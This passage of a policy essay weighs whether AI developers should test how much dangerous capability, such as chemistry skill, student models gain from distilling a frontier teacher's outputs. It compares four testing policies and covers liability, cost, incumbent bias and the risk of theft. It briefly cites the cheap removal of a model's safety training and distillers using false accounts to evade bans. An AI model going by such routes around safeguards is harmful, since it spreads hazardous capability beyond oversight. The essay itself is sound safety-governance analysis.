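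But this leaves out people whom regulators can't reach, such as those who never publish their students or who work in countries that won't enforce American or European rules. Wildeford and Bearman consider it impractical for American developers to take direct legal action against Chinese companies. They propose that the US government restrict exports to distillers and sanction both the distillers and the resellers that supply them. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

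Even American law may not help much. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that training on a model's ordinary outputs is unlikely to infringe copyrights or patents or misappropriate trade secrets. Breaking the developer's terms of service isn't usually a computer crime either, although using false accounts to get around a ban might be. Licences also offer limited protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

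A developer is still responsible when other people are responsible too. Williams and colleagues compare the general problem to the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines and developed a disease that exposure at any two would have caused. Each company can claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. The comparison fits a student with several teachers well, though Williams and colleagues raise it only as a possible legal risk and don't apply it to distillation.

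Students in the chemistry experiment gained little or nothing from textbooks but a great deal from a frontier model's answers. An unusually effective teacher gives its developer more reason to investigate what a student might do with its answers, even if the law never makes the developer liable for the student's actions. A critic could object that nobody expects the publisher of a chemistry textbook to find out what readers might do with it, but the experiment suggests that the two cases differ.

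The fairest division is for each party to test what it controls. The teacher's developer can test which outputs are safe to sell. The developer of an open-weight model can test how much other models' outputs could raise that model's abilities, as Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest. Whoever trains a student can test the final model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* similarly spreads responsibility, examining how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack.

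### Would the test take too much time and money?

A thorough test would be expensive and would need staff who could otherwise do other safety work. The time it takes is probably the greater obstacle, since companies often have only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

The developer can do much of the testing before the teacher is finished. Only 27 of the 108 training runs in the earlier cost estimate use the new teacher's answers, so the developer can do most of the other 81 in advance and reuse them for later releases. It can also start with an unfinished version of the teacher, then repeat only the most informative runs on the final version.

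A harder objection is that the same effort might reduce more risk elsewhere. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) warned that a narrow focus on preventing distillation could draw resources away from stopping hackers and insiders who might steal a model's weights. A thief gets the entire model, while a distiller has to train another one and may recover only part of the original's ability. A company with weak security should therefore fix that first. But if a company can afford to train a frontier model, the cost of a test is a weak excuse for having neither good security nor the test.

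### Does the safety argument protect incumbents?

Large AI companies profit when other companies can't learn from their models. Sokhansanj worries that safety restrictions could become a new property right, favouring established companies over competitors and open models. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, goes further. According to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), Tan would "do nothing" about Chinese distillation and suggests that the United States could have its own distillation regime.

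A release decision should also take into account the benefits of open models. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers can inspect these models and check their developers' claims, that hospitals and other users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and that people can adapt the models to languages that commercial developers neglect. Many open models have learned from larger ones, so broad limits on distillation would affect them.

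However, a test doesn't restrict anyone, and its results could weaken the case for restrictions. If students gain no hazardous skill from full reasoning traces, a developer can't honestly cite that risk as a reason to hide them. Sokhansanj argues that policymakers don't yet know how much distillation contributes to the danger, and notes that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than its rivals did but still had one of China's strongest models. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was much larger, which makes that example less persuasive.

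Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, investigate whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether existing open-weight models provide the same help, and which kinds of access matter most. A test of teaching would measure largely the same things. Sokhansanj also accepts that evidence of a serious risk could justify stronger measures, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to restrict distillation before anyone has that evidence.

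A developer that runs the test privately could still publish only the results that suit its business. Toner recommends giving the government the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and mentions the option of having independent auditors examine sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. Either arrangement would let outsiders check whether a restriction has a safety basis and whether it is broader than necessary. In the chemistry experiment, training on more distant subjects helped students much less, so a developer might need to restrict only a few subjects.

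### Could the test itself be dangerous?

A successful test leaves the developer with a dangerous student. The developer usually already has a more dangerous model, the low-refusal version of the teacher, but the student could be much easier to steal. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes. A 70-billion-parameter student stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. It also needs far less hardware to run.

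Publishing the results carries a separate risk, since distillers could learn from a detailed report which teacher and questions work best. Kaunismaa and colleagues acknowledged that their own paper posed risks. They informed model developers before publishing it and left out sensitive details, but argued that keeping the finding secret wouldn't stop attackers from discovering it.

A developer can reduce the first risk by deleting the students after the test, and the second by publishing the scores without the training data. The remaining danger is another reason not to run the test when the result couldn't affect a decision.

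### Four policies

The table compares four possible rules.

| Policy | Decisions a result could change | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the teacher only | Safeguards, staged access, delay, and whether to publish the teacher's weights | What a student can learn from permitted answers |
| Test teaching when the teacher nears a threshold | Visible reasoning, customer checks, staged access and delay | Weaker teachers used together, and better students that appear later |
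| Test teaching for every frontier release | The same decisions, with earlier warning | Better students that appear later, and teachers below the frontier |
| Test each student before its own release | The student's safeguards, delay, and whether to publish its weights | Students that nobody publishes or submits for testing |

Testing only the teacher is enough for models far below every threshold. It also covers most of the danger when a developer plans to publish the weights, if the test includes worst-case fine-tuning. For a closed model above a threshold, it can show that the developer needs strong safeguards, but not whether hiding the model's reasoning or checking customers would keep students below the threshold.

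**Testing near a threshold** focuses the work on teachers for which the result is most likely to matter. Testing should start when the teacher's score without safeguards comes within a set margin of the threshold. The margin should allow for measurement error and for students that outscore their teachers. If the threshold is 60, each might justify 5 points, so testing would begin at 50.

No company appears to have published rules for acting on the result. Different outcomes would point to different responses:

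| If a student crosses the threshold after training on... | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning traces, but not summaries | Keep the full traces hidden |
| Ordinary answers, but only in very large numbers | Check the identity of high-volume customers and limit their use |
| A few thousand ordinary answers | Vet customers who want detailed help with the relevant subject, or delay wider access |
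| The best public model's answers as well | Warn governments and open-weight developers, since restricting the new teacher alone would achieve little |

Wildeford and Bearman recommend identity checks, especially for high-volume customers, and Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers could offer some scientific abilities only to vetted users. Vetting would burden students and small laboratories, so a developer should be able to show that it addresses a measured risk. Delaying the release is useful only if something improves in the meantime. A few weeks could allow a developer to strengthen an output filter or defenders to fix software flaws, but would do little about a student model that can learn the same skill elsewhere.

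The test gives only a lower bound on what the teacher can teach, so a reassuring result shouldn't lead a developer to weaken safeguards.

**Testing every frontier release** would catch a teacher that scores modestly itself but is unusually good at passing on its skills. It would also show how quickly the danger is growing. But many of these tests would involve models too weak to raise a serious concern. For these models, a small study with one student might be enough, followed by a full test if the student does unexpectedly well.

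**Testing each student** measures the combined effect of all its teachers and any later training, which no test of a single teacher can do. It also comes at the best time to influence the decision whether to release the student's weights openly, because the student's developer can still keep them private. However, it can't change what the teacher's developer has already sold.

The rule would also need a minimum level of capability. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, far too many for a full evaluation of each. A student may also change after its developer tests it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that the evaluation of an open-weight model doesn't apply to versions that other people modify, and cite an experiment that removed a large model's safety training for less than $200.

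Testing teaching near a threshold is the best of the four options for a teacher's developer, but testing capable students before release is also necessary. The developer should also test older models it still sells, since distillers can turn to those when a new model is better protected.
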